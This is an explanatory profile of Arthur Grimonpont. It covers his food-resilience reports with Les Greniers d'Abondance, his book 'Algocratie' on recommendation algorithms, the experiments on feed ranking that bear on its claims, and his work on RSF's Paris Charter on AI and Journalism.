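# Arthur Grimonpont: from food-resilience engineering to AI work at Reporters Without Borders

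## Who is Arthur Grimonpont, and what did he do on food resilience?

Arthur Grimonpont is a French engineer who heads the work on artificial intelligence (AI) and global issues at the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF, its French initials). RSF's projects include the evacuation of journalists from Afghanistan and press-freedom centres in Ukraine, according to IGF (2025), the programme of the Internet Governance Forum. Grimonpont's earlier published work was about food, particularly whether France could feed its people through droughts, oil shortages and other shocks. He co-founded Les Greniers d'Abondance (roughly, "the granaries of plenty"), an association that studies the weak points of the food system and helps local authorities plan for them.

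The association's 2020 credits describe him as a research engineer in regional planning, which covers land use, towns and infrastructure. *We're trapped on social media just because everyone else is using it* (2025), an interview in the Catalan newspaper Ara, introduces him as an engineer by training and a consultant by profession. No reliable public source names his engineering school, his degree or the years he studied.

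The later dates are firmer. Grimonpont and the ecologist Félix Lallemand created the association Les Greniers d'Abondance in 2018, according to *Quelle pertinence de l'usage de la notion de résilience* (Lamine, Magda and Darnhofer, 2024). *Résilience alimentaire*, the association's short summary for local politicians, dates the founding to the end of that year and puts the membership at more than 120 volunteers. The association's main report followed in 2020. In 2022 Actes Sud published his essay "Algocratie", about the power of the recommendation algorithms that choose and order what each user sees on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. He was still signing as the association's president in March 2023. With RSF, he worked on the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, ten principles for the media that RSF and 16 partners published in November 2023. By June 2025 he was RSF's head of AI and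 global issues.

Grimonpont says his work on food resilience led to his work on AI. He told Ara that his NGO had put time and money into a carefully sourced study of climate and food, but that the platforms' algorithms did not promote it because it did not catch people's attention immediately. He said the study was 3,000 pages long, but the 2020 report has 184, so he or the translator probably made a mistake.

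### The 2020 report

That report is Les Greniers d'Abondance's *Vers la résilience alimentaire* ("Towards food resilience", 2020), which reached its second edition in September 2020. Grimonpont and Lallemand coordinated it. About forty other people, all unpaid, shared the research, writing, checking, illustration and layout, and eighteen outside specialists, including agronomists, geographers and a market gardener, advised on the text. The credits give no author for individual chapters, so the arguments belong to the association rather than to Grimonpont alone.

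The association wrote mainly for French local authorities, especially the intercommunalités, groups of communes that pool their services (France had 1,255 of them at the start of 2020). These bodies already have powers over planning, water, sewage, waste and public canteens, so they have some influence over every stage from farming to waste. But no public body has a duty to feed the population. Towns let private firms take over that job after the industrial revolution. The association quotes a group of senators who judged that the state's emergency plans work for a few days but not for a long crisis over a wide area. The volunteers deliberately did not go into detail on national and European measures. They also warned that they had discussed power relations and conflicts of interest only in places.

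They define food resilience as the capacity of a food system and its parts to guarantee food security over time, despite varied and unforeseen disturbances. This adapts a definition that Tendall and other researchers in Switzerland proposed in 2015. Food security, as the UN's Committee on World Food Security defines it, means that all inhabitants can obtain enough healthy food at all times, without physical, social or economic barriers.

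Three caveats come with the definition:

- The present system has little resilience to preserve, so the aim is to transform it rather than to shore it up.
- Resilience comes in degrees, which differ from one kind of disturbance to another and change over time.
- A system can be very resilient and still rest on inequality and exploitation, so resilience replaces neither sustainability nor justice as a goal.

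The first part of the report covers five threats: climate change, the loss of wild and cultivated species, soil degradation, the depletion of energy and minerals, and economic and political instability. For each, Les Greniers d'Abondance separate slow deterioration from sudden crisis, reasoning that a worn-down system breaks more easily. For example, if the world warms by about 3°C by 2100, the soil in most French départements in an average spring around 2055 would be as dry as in years that now count as dry to extremely dry. The reference for "extremely dry" is 2003, when yields of the main crops fell by an average of 20 to 30 per cent across the country, as they did in 1976.

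The insect figures need more care. Les Greniers d'Abondance cites a fall of about 75 per cent over some thirty years in German nature reserves, another of 67 per cent in meadows over ten years, and anecdotal evidence that French cars' windscreens now stay clear of insects. The danger to food is real, since about three quarters of crop species, which supply more than a third of world production, depend on insects for pollination. But in its short summary for politicians, the association dropped the footnote and wrote that two thirds of insects had deserted the meadows. A reader could easily mistake a result from particular study sites for a national count.

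The association reports that in some regions wind and rain erode soil more than ten times faster than it forms from rock. It also cites a 2001 estimate that about 40 per cent of French arable land lacks organic matter.

The boldest pages are about oil. Feeding the French takes energy equal to about 33 million tonnes of oil a year, compared with 150 million for the country's total final consumption. Farms themselves burn less than 5 per cent of the country's petroleum products. The weak points are the fertiliser plants, the food factories, and the lorries supplying shops that hold very little stock. When protesters blockaded British refineries and fuel depots in 2000, supermarkets were rationing food in less than a week.

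These claims are well founded. The association also relied on a 2018 warning from the International Energy Agency to tell its readers to expect world oil supply to shrink before 2025. World output in 2025 was above its 2018 level, so the forecast was wrong, at least about the date. The volunteers had partly guarded against such an error by choosing what they call a no-regret strategy, meaning measures that do good whatever the crisis and whenever it arrives. Whether a given measure meets that standard depends on its details.

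### One course of action, from problem to measure

The second part of the report sets out eleven courses of action, including bringing more people into farming, protecting farmland, diversifying crops and seeds, building local mills and storage, and eating more plants. The eleventh, on recycling nutrients, shows how the association responds to a global threat with a measure that a council can order.

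Harvesting removes nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium from the field. People flush away most of the nutrients they eat, and most kitchen waste goes to incinerators or landfill, so farmers replace the lost nutrients with mineral fertiliser. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser with natural gas, phosphorus and potassium are mined with machines that run on oil, and sulphur is a by-product of refining. Manure reduces this dependence less than it appears to, because the animals mostly eat crops grown with mineral fertiliser. An energy shock can therefore reduce the supply of fertiliser, and then harvests. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, production and use of nitrogen fertiliser in the region fell by 70 per cent, and yields fell too.

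In the nineteenth century, most French towns had works that turned the contents of cesspits into fertiliser. The practice faded during the twentieth century as modern sewage treatment spread. Les Greniers d'Abondance want to use human waste as fertiliser again, starting with urine, which holds most of the nutrients, is easy to collect separately, and can be used on fields after a month or more in a tank. Faeces add carbon and phosphorus but need composting to kill pathogens and parasites.

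A local authority can start by installing dry urinals and toilets that keep urine apart, with tanks underneath, when it builds or renovates a public building. A primary school for 60 children at Saint-Germé, in the south-west, already has seven dry toilets and five dry urinals. The next steps are to require separate urine collection in the specifications for new housing, as planners in Paris intended for a district of 250 homes, and to find farmers who will take the product. In Tanum, a Swedish municipality of 13,000 people, about 500 houses had urine-separating toilets by 2009, and the municipality organised collection and supply to local farms. Kitchen waste needs its own collection or shared composters, with charges that rise with the volume people throw out.

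The association has estimated what this could yield. If 200 volunteers each produced 1.3 litres of urine a day and the collectors recovered 75 per cent of it, two months would give about 12 cubic metres. At 5 grams of nitrogen per litre, that would contain about 60 kilograms of nitrogen, enough to spread 30 kilograms on each of two hectares of wheat. At 3.5 tonnes per hectare, the field would produce 7 tonnes of grain, enough for 8.4 tonnes of bread, or more than 30,000 baguettes.

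The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is optimistic. Wheat grain is a little under 2 per cent nitrogen, so a crop of 3.5 tonnes removes around 60 kilograms per hectare. The urine replaces only about half of that, and the soil or an earlier crop of clover or beans has to supply the rest. By the same figures, each hectare needs a year's urine from about 17 people even at this light dose, so the scheme needs whole districts and a proper supply chain, not just a school or two.

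There is a decent case for calling this a no-regret measure, because less nitrogen and phosphorus in the sewage means cheaper treatment and cleaner rivers whether or not gas runs short. But urine crystals clog the separate pipes, the equipment takes money and skills, and in 2020 the supply chains were still forming. The case is weakest on drug residues. The association calls the risk relatively minor compared with that of the manure and sewage sludge farmers already spread, but this comparison doesn't measure the risk itself. Progress is easy to check with the proposed indicators, which are the share of kitchen waste composted, the share of nutrients returned to farmland and the volumes collected.

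### The 2023 text: changing the rules

In March 2023 the Fondation Daniel et Nina Carasso, which funds work on sustainable food, published a booklet on lessons from the Covid-19 crisis about local food supply. The foundation invited two contributors to explain food resilience. Deroche-Leydier (2023), in *La résilience alimentaire*, wrote from a research perspective, and Grimonpont wrote from that of civil society. His contribution is a single page, but he is its only named author, so it is better evidence of his own position than the collective report.

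He begins with the 2020 definition and then says that others have largely corrupted its meaning. The association had meant the resilience of the whole food system, but politicians and others had come to mean the resilience of the companies that dominate it. Grimonpont treats the two as different and sometimes opposed. Supermarket chains and large food manufacturers are powerful enough to influence political decisions, and they can use that power to keep the system vulnerable, with heavy dependence on fossil fuels, production concentrated in few hands and places, and money divided unfairly. Helping such a company through a crisis may therefore make the next crisis worse.

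He then turns to local action, about which he is less hopeful than the association was in 2020. Its summary for politicians argued that year that, with Europe and the French state showing little ambition, local councillors could play a decisive role. In 2023 Grimonpont writes that the efforts of farmers, citizens and local authorities are bound to stay marginal unless large-scale policies change the rules they work under. For such policies he points to a second book by the association, "Qui veille au grain ?" (2022), which proposes a national strategy.

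This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since the 2020 report already acknowledged that national and European authorities could remove regulatory obstacles and provide money. In a single page he has no room to prove his point, and he gives no example of a local project that stalled for lack of national rules. The nutrient chapter has examples that support his later view over the report's. A council can install dry urinals, but it cannot change the rules of organic farming, which in 2020 made human urine awkward to use on organic farms. At the start of 2016 only 125 French local authorities collected kitchen waste separately, and it took a national law to set the goal of doing so everywhere by 2025.

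### Is "food resilience" too loose a notion?

Grimonpont blamed powerful companies for the drift in the meaning of "resilience". Lamine and colleagues (a sociologist, an ecologist and an agronomist) think the word itself is the deeper problem. Ecologists used it to describe how a system absorbs a disturbance and reorganises while keeping its main functions. They didn't mean it as praise, since a poverty trap can also be resilient. As the word moved into food policy, it became a goal and narrowed to securing supplies, preferably local ones. In the Ardèche, in southern France, the three researchers saw "resilience" crowd out "sustainability" in local food projects submitted in 2021, and saw attention shift from how farmers produce to relocating production. They give no count, and their observation covers only one area.

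They argue that using the word "resilience" this loosely hides the ecological damage farming does and the power relations inside the food system. They think anyone who uses the word should have to state the resilience of what, against what, and for whom.

The 2020 report does fairly well on the first two. It names the food system as the object and describes five threats. On ecology, its third caveat explicitly separates resilience from sustainability, and its courses of action include agroecology and a more plant-based diet. In a footnote, Lamine and colleagues cite the association as an exception that ties resilience to a stronger form of sustainability. The report's definition of food security gives a formal answer to "for whom", namely all inhabitants, but doesn't identify who would lose land, markets or income in the change. The association had also admitted to doing little on power.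 On these points the criticism holds for the report, but much less for Grimonpont's 2023 page, which made a similar complaint a year before Lamine and colleagues.

Moreover, the protection comes from the caveats, not the definition. On its own, the definition would fit a country with vast grain stores, cheap diesel and ruined soils, at least until the soils gave out. The association's report defines food resilience as the capacity of a food system, but its summary for politicians leaves out the caveats and defines it as the capacity of a territory. This is one of the shifts the three researchers describe.

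Researchers have not settled the matter either. Deroche-Leydier explains that most studies start from Tendall and colleagues' definition but use different methods: some researchers build indicators, others ask farmers how they perceive risk, and others examine relations between producers, shops and buyers. She takes this as a reason to spell out each use of the term, and proposes studying resilience as something that networks of people acquire together.

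The report answers the objection about cause and effect least well. The association lists features that should make a food system more resilient, such as diversity, local autonomy, loosely connected units that can help one another, and cohesion among the people involved. Lamine and colleagues doubt that anyone has demonstrated such links, and they object to applying principles like diversity and connectivity from ecosystems to societies, where people have intentions and conflicts. They also criticise CRATer, the association's online calculator for diagnosing a territory's food resilience, as one of several tools that describe a present or desired state without showing how to get from one to the other, though they mention it only in passing and do not examine its indicators. The report does give reasons why diversity or autonomy ought to help, and it cites a few historical shocks consistent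 with them, such as Cuba's after 1991, when the country lost about 70 per cent of its synthetic fertilisers and pesticides and farm output fell by 45 per cent in three years. Cuba's experience illustrates the danger of dependence, but it does not show that a French district with more varied farms and its own mill would come through a similar shock better than its neighbours.

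## What does his book "Algocratie" argue, and does the evidence support it?

Actes Sud released "Algocratie" on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to a Canadian bookseller's entry, *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes* (2022).

Booksellers list the book under two subtitles. The Canadian entry has "the tyranny of algorithms", while the edition of 27 August 2025 has "Vivre libre à l'heure des algorithmes" ("Living free in the age of algorithms"). The second is probably the original, because the Catalan translation, *Algoritmocràcia* (Llibres del Segle, 2023), already used a Catalan version of it.

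The bookseller's entry for the new edition, *Algocratie* (Grimonpont, Herrmann and Jancovici, 2025), lists Lou Herrmann and Jean-Marc Jancovici with Grimonpont but doesn't give their roles. Jancovici is a French engineer known for books and talks on energy and climate. Booksellers often list preface writers and illustrators as authors, so the entry doesn't show that either of them co-wrote the text. The new edition has 352 pages, up from 276, but the pages are smaller and their total area is about 7 per cent less, so the extra pages aren't evidence of new material.

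The word "algocracy" predates Grimonpont's book. Relations (2022), a Quebec magazine, credits the term to the scholar Aneesh and discusses it alongside several similar terms for control by algorithms, with examples such as Amazon warehouse workers who take their orders from software. In French, Magos (2022) used it in the title *Résister à l'algocratie* six months before Grimonpont's book came out. Bersini (2023) later published another book called *Algocratie*, about whether we will give power to algorithms. Grimonpont uses the word more narrowly, for the power of platforms' recommendation algorithms over social, political and cultural life.

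### From attention to public decisions

The publisher's summary and Grimonpont's June 2025 interview with Ara outline the book's argument. Five billion people have let a handful of technology companies organise much of their lives, mostly without realising it. They spend two and a half hours a day on social media and choose less and less of what they see there. According to Grimonpont, algorithms pick almost everything people watch on TikTok, and a couple of years earlier they picked about 70 per cent of the videos people watched on YouTube.

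These companies sell advertising, so they design their algorithms to show whatever best holds people's attention. Grimonpont thinks that false, hateful and divisive posts hold attention well because they shock. The publisher's summary calls the result "la sélection par le pire", or selection by the worst, in which ignorance, lies and outrage beat knowledge, honesty and nuance by default. People then no longer agree on even basic facts, and such a society cannot deal with a problem like climate change.

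This can happen without anyone planning it. Grimonpont told Ara that most misinformation comes from people who sincerely believe it. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat used to get no help from the media, but now gets it from an algorithm. He still thinks the far right gains most, because its leaders use false and divisive messages more than their opponents do.

Grimonpont became interested in the subject because his association's food study reached few people, and he came to see the way information is ranked as an obstacle to solving climate change at all. He compared the attempt to crossing the Atlantic in a storm with no chart and a drunken captain. The study's fate is weak evidence for this view, because a long technical report on food supply would find few readers under almost any ranking, and he gave no figures for how far it spread.

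Suppose someone opens an app during a drought, and the software has to rank three posts. It predicts how many seconds the person will spend on each, based on their past behaviour. A second version multiplies each predicted time by a reliability score between 0 and 1.

| Invented post | Predicted seconds | Rank by time | Reliability | Seconds × reliability | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video claiming that officials are hiding a full reservoir | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |
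| Farmer's angry speech about city people | 35 | 2 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 2 |
| Local newspaper's report on water restrictions | 20 | 3 | 0.9 | 18 | 1 |

The first version puts the rumour at the top because this user will probably watch it longest, not because it is false. If they do, the software will be more likely to show them something similar tomorrow. Real platforms predict several reactions at once, including views, clicks and watch time, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

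The second version is worse for the company because the top post now holds the user for 20 seconds instead of 50. The ranking is also sensitive to the reliability scores, so whoever sets them has a lot of power. If someone rates the rumour at 0.4 instead of 0.2, it scores 20 and returns to the top.

### A democracy of information

Grimonpont wants the public to have that power. The 2022 summary describes the book as a sketch of how a "democracy of information" could help build collective intelligence, and the 2025 summary urges readers to become the algorithms' masters. Neither defines "democracy of information", but Grimonpont gives a rough idea of it in the interview. He compares platforms to giant shopping malls, where the owner decides what happens and pushes as much advertising at visitors as possible. Platform owners like to describe them as public squares, but public authorities maintain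 a real public square under democratic rules.

His first demand is a law forcing platforms to amplify good-quality content. Citizens could vote on what counts as good, or someone could examine whether a newsroom's journalists follow a code of ethics, cross-check their facts and protect their sources. The interviewer found the idea of a vote frightening. Grimonpont replied that people know perfectly well when they are consuming rubbish, just as nobody thinks fast food is healthy.

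Checking the newsroom's methods is the better of the two ideas, because nobody has to judge whether every post is true. But it favours organisations that look like newsrooms. For example, a boost reserved for professional journalism would not have directly helped his own association's food study.

Grimonpont returns to the fast-food comparison throughout the interview. Asked whether there was a healthy way to be on social media, he said it was like asking how to eat healthily in a fast-food restaurant with no menu, where the staff bring you only what you are addicted to. He concludes that teaching people to judge what they read is necessary but can't be enough, since not everyone can act as a part-time journalist all day. That is plausible, but his evidence that healthy-eating campaigns fail is weak. He points out that cities are full of fast-food advertisements, but this reflects the restaurants'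 spending and is little evidence of what the campaigns achieved.

Grimonpont argues that people stay on platforms, despite the harm they do, because everyone else is there. He cites a University of Chicago study that asked students how much someone would have to pay them to give up TikTok. They wanted about 50 euros a month, but if their friends would leave too, they were willing to pay about 30 dollars a month themselves. He concludes that many people would welcome a law that got everybody out together or made the platforms better.

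This is his best argument for regulation over individual choice. If each person's decision depends on everyone else's, heavy use doesn't prove that users are satisfied. But the students answered a question about leaving TikTok, and we can't infer from their answers which ranking they would prefer if they stayed, or whether older users feel the same way.

He also wants strict identity checks, but his case for them is less convincing. He argues that almost nobody minds walking through a public square with their face uncovered, but people crossing a square don't normally have to give its owner proof of identity. He also says Facebook deletes 6 billion fake accounts a year, and takes this as a sign that it has more fake accounts than real ones. The number of deleted accounts doesn't show how many fake ones remain. Dissidents and journalists' sources can have good reasons to hide their names,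 and Grimonpont did not tell Ara how his system would protect them.

He has also argued for a public social network, though he doesn't expect a better product to win by itself. He says hundreds of alternatives already exist and lose because their makers didn't design them to win the race for attention, so he would first change the rules for everyone.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

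Published reviews of the book are hard to find, and the Catalan bookseller's promise of irrefutable data is advertising. Experiments on real users are a better test, and they support part of Grimonpont's causal claim. Ranking changes what people see, and it can shift their opinions and feelings a little. The evidence that it makes the public much more divided or more ignorant is considerably weaker.

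The largest early research project produced evidence against his argument. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw, and they published most of the results in 2023. In one experiment they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in political attitudes or polarisation. Other teams in the project cut reshared posts, moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed or removed political advertisements, and also found no effect on polarisation.

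These results do not rule out harm from the algorithms. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives two reasons. Recommendations may already have shaped whom a person follows, and a few months of a different feed don't undo that. A chronological feed also still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first of these explanations in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. Because users could already choose between the two feeds, the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

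Switching to the algorithmic feed moved people's political views to the right. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions, but appeared after only seven weeks.

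Turning the algorithm off changed none of these opinions, which matches the results from Meta. This is probably because people who had switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

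The same experiment provides the best evidence for Grimonpont's complaint that important information loses out. News organisations supplied about 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while the shares from political activists and entertainers rose. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes. He made a similar complaint to Ara about Facebook, but the English text garbles it. In it, the platform's amplification of news quadruples between 2018 and 2024, yet he calls this perhaps the largest act of censorship in history, so he presumably meant that it fell to a quarter.

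These results fit his theory less well in two respects. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. They also can't say that the pursuit of engagement caused the shift to the right, because a platform's owner can have other aims. But an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts well before Elon Musk bought the company, so Musk's preferences can't be the whole explanation.

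### Does the worst really win?

Hostile political posts affect people, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

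After three days without any change, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group for a week and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The margins of error are wide, and the first result could be anywhere from almost zero to 4 points. But the two changes are similar in size and go in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts caused them. People also felt angrier and sadder while reading hostile posts, but this had faded by the end of the experiment.

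So a platform that shows people more of this material probably makes them a little more hostile. But a finding by Piccardi and colleagues complicates Grimonpont's argument that ranking by engagement shows them more of it. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The researchers think current algorithms probably amplify hostile posts anyway, because they amplify politics in general. The hostility would then be a by-product, and a weaker effect than selection by the worst.

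Other research is more supportive of his argument. Stray and colleagues list studies, including a field experiment on toxic posts, in which posts got more engagement when they were sensational, moralising, toxic or hostile to the other side. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closest to testing the mechanism itself. In a controlled experiment, a ranking that was personalised and also rewarded engagement led people towards more extreme content and polarised the audience. The experiment tested the two features together, so it doesn't show how much engagement alone contributed.

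The claim that lies prevail by default seems too strong. Stray and colleagues cite growing evidence that people fairly rarely see or engage with misleading or untrustworthy material. The typical feed is not mostly lies, though such material can still do harm, because a small share of a very large number of posts is still a lot of posts.

### Would better ranking help?

The experiment by Stray and colleagues is also the closest thing to a test of Grimonpont's main remedy. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative, Add News, inserted posts on subjects that interested the user, drawn from 95 credible, politically varied news sources, until news made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed.

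Add News reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, a very small effect but one of the two largest among the five alternatives. All five together narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth.

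The result on knowledge matters more for Grimonpont's argument. He told Ara that the information system is making people "increasingly stupid at a rapid pace", and amplifying good journalism is meant to leave the public better informed. Stray and colleagues designed Add News to increase people's knowledge of the news, but it had no significant effect on that knowledge. Its users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued.

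The results that bear on revenue are more favorable to his argument. Across the five alternatives, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If better ranking reduces use so little, it is harder to argue that a law requiring it would ruin the business. The increase on X also casts some doubt on his picture of platforms as perfectly designed to capture attention, since outsiders achieved it with a browser extension.

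Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made such a change for everyone. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The politicians, activists and journalists who wrote the posts were also still writing for the old algorithms. Grimonpont's law would change their incentives too, an effect that no experiment on a few thousand users can measure.

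## What was his part in the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism?

Grimonpont was the rapporteur of the commission that wrote the Paris Charter. RSF convened the commission in the summer of 2023, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, chaired it.

The project began in July with 21 members from 13 countries, according to the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA, 2023), which joined as a partner. The final list, on the website of the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), has 32 members from 20 countries. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI critic Gary Marcus, the global news director of Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the heads of several press-freedom groups.

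RSF wanted a shared text because it thought no outlet had enough incentive to be careful alone. A newsroom that checks every AI-written line will publish less, and at a higher cost, than a rival that doesn't. Ressa said at the launch that economic competition should not dictate how fast the media adopt the technology.

The commission held its first working meeting on 22 August and, according to RSF, identified the founding principles there. RSF accepted outside contributions until 11 October and published the charter on 10 November. In a January 2024 op-ed in the Taipei Times, RSF mentioned 700 comments and "five months of meetings", but it published the charter less than three months after the first working meeting.

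### What the rapporteur did

A rapporteur usually prepares a group's documents, keeps track of its discussions and turns them into a text for the members to approve. For example, Şimşek is rapporteur for a group on AI and reliable information that Luxembourg, Ukraine and Spain co-chair, and wrote the background paper the group works from (Şimşek, 2026).

GIJN lists Grimonpont separately after the 32 members, so he served the commission without being one of them. The job can carry a lot of influence, since whoever writes a draft chooses the words that the others debate, but RSF has not published drafts or minutes that would show which words were his. Reuters Institute's *Exploring RSF's new AI charter for journalism* (2023), the announcement of an online seminar on 6 December 2023, names him as the only speaker and calls him the project manager. He evidently ran much of the work and probably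 did some of the drafting, but the positions in the charter are the commission's.

Grimonpont's name is not on the working paper that RSF put online for the commission either. *Challenges raised by AI regarding the right to information* (2023) is unsigned, and WAN-IFRA republished it "with the authors' permission" without naming them. Grimonpont may well have been one of them. The paper gives the same figures for social media use as the publisher's summary of "Algocratie" and makes the same complaint about ranking by engagement. This is weak evidence, however, because the figures are public statistics and the complaint was common by 2023.

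### The working paper

The paper follows the news from gathering to distribution. Journalists gathering news face fake photographs, video and audio that cost little to make, and may also dismiss a real recording as fake. Detection software is unlikely to solve this, according to the paper, because many experts expect the generators to improve just as fast. Watermarks and secure metadata help only when the people who make or use a tool choose to add them. Many journalists also find their stories on social media, so recommendation algorithms influence what they cover.

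The authors' main worry about processing is that newsrooms will depend on systems they cannot inspect. Many journalists already used chatbots in 2023, but only a minority of newsrooms had guidelines. A chatbot's output depends on training data and hidden instructions that its maker controls. The authors think the resulting biases can be more insidious than factual errors because they are harder to check.

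A few companies already controlled news distribution. Google Search and Google News supplied between 40 and 75 per cent of the outside traffic to publishers' websites, depending on the region, and search companies mostly kept their ranking criteria private. Two thirds of publishers in one international survey were also experimenting with AI to select or recommend stories on their own sites and apps.

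The paper's final part, on money, is the most persuasive. As the cost of producing one more article approaches zero, outlets that publish a few good articles have to compete with outlets that publish huge numbers. Chatbots may also answer readers' questions without sending them to the source, which takes income from the organisations that pay reporters. Chatbots cannot go to council meetings, so fewer reporters would mean less new information for readers and chatbots to draw on. The paper's claim that language models have no underlying model of reality was open to dispute even in 2023, but the economic argument doesn't depend on it and, if anything, gets stronger as chatbots improve.

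### The ten principles

In plain words, the charter asks for the following:

1. Journalistic ethics guide the choice and use of technology.
2. People stay in charge of editorial decisions.
3. AI systems pass an independent evaluation before journalists use them.
4. Media outlets answer for everything they publish.
5. They tell the public how they use AI.
6. They make it possible to trace where content came from and how it has changed.
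7. They keep authentic material clearly apart from synthetic material.
8. Software that personalises or recommends news protects its diversity and integrity.
9. Journalists and the media take part in the governance of AI.
10. In dealings with AI companies, they defend journalism's ethics and its income.

The charter's eighth principle is the closest to Grimonpont's book. Under it, outlets should recommend varied and nuanced views and, where possible, let readers switch the recommendations off.

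The second and fourth principles make people responsible for what AI does in a newsroom. Editors must decide deliberately to use a system, define its purpose and limits, monitor its effects and be able to turn it off at any time. The outlet must also assign each responsibility to a person in advance, so it can't blame the supplier when something goes wrong.

Under the charter, outlets have to tell the public when AI plays a "significant" part in how they make their journalism or deliver it to readers. They should put a notice beside the content and keep a public record of the AI systems they use and have used. The charter doesn't define "significant". An article written by AI clearly qualifies, but newsrooms have to decide for themselves about less obvious cases, such as software that transcribes interviews or suggests headlines.

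Tracing content depends on technical standards, some of which come from IPTC, an international body for the news industry. Its metadata labels for photos and videos can show that AI created or edited a file, and related standards record a file's origin and later changes. The charter tells outlets to use such tools whenever possible, and to treat content that doesn't meet the standards as potentially misleading until they have checked it thoroughly. This is demanding because a witness's phone video of an air strike will often have no such record. Even a perfect record shows only where a file came from, and someone can still put a false caption on a genuine photograph.

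The charter calls for the media to have a place in any international oversight of AI. It says they should press for rules that respect democracy and cultural diversity, and report on AI's effects accurately and critically. Those two roles can conflict, since a publisher that lobbies on AI law and sells its archive to an AI company has an interest in how its reporters cover both. RSF itself lobbied the EU in 2024, with recommendations that drew partly on the charter.

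### An AI-written summary with a mistake in it

Suppose a regional newspaper uses AI to write a summary at the top of each article. A reporter writes that the council has postponed a decision on closing the swimming pool, but the AI writes that the council has closed it.

The newspaper is responsible for the mistake, just as it would be if a sub-editor had made it. It should already have assigned someone on the staff to oversee the summaries, and the editors should be able to switch them off that afternoon. Readers should have seen a notice that AI wrote the summary, but that doesn't excuse the error. The provenance rules help even less, because a perfect record of how the summary was made would not show that it was wrong.

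An independent evaluation might have shown how often the software makes such mistakes. But the charter sets no acceptable error rate, and an editor could reasonably ask whether one false summary in a thousand is too many.

It also has no specific rule on corrections, which it leaves to ordinary journalistic ethics, and it doesn't expressly require a person to read every AI-written text before publication. Other policies are clearer about review. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows a newsroom to publish chatbot answers that nobody has reviewed, provided it has safeguards and monitors them regularly. AFP is much stricter. Its chairman, Fabrice Fries, told Chen (2026), in *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*, that AI may assist its journalism but "we cannot generate content with AI". On a plain reading, AFP's rule would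 have barred the summary.

The charter does not bind Apple. If Apple's AI software, Apple Intelligence, wrote the false summary on the reader's phone and attached the newspaper's name to it, the newspaper could only campaign for better rules under the ninth principle, or make accuracy a condition of any licence it sells under the tenth. RSF planned to use Apple Intelligence in a talk at a Greek journalism forum in September 2025 as an example of how not to treat news, according to iMEdD's programme entry, *How to (not) roll out AI in newsrooms*.

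### Why the publishers refused

WAN-IFRA, which represents more than 18,000 publications, took part in the drafting but declined to endorse the charter. It generally welcomed the ten points as an initial framework but objected to the third, on independent evaluation. Its chief executive, Vincent Peyrègne, called the prospects of that section "unrealistic". He argued that publishers bear the legal responsibility for what they print, so they should choose their own tools and safeguards, partly on commercial grounds, rather than hand the decision to "an undetermined external body". Martha Ramos, who represented WAN-IFRA on the commission, added that AI was changing too fast for evaluation in advance.

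The practical objection is a good one. The charter says journalism support groups should be involved, but not who would run the evaluation, who would pay for it or whether a newsroom would need a new one each time the supplier updated the model. A local paper with six journalists could not organise this. Peyrègne's argument from legal responsibility is weaker, because a publisher can commission an outside test and still make the final decision. However, the charter's demand that the test "robustly demonstrate" ethical compliance comes close to giving the evaluator a veto. Leaving each company to set its own standards also brings back the competitive pressure the charter was meant to relieve, and in July Peyrègne had wanted the profession to act "in a concerted manner".

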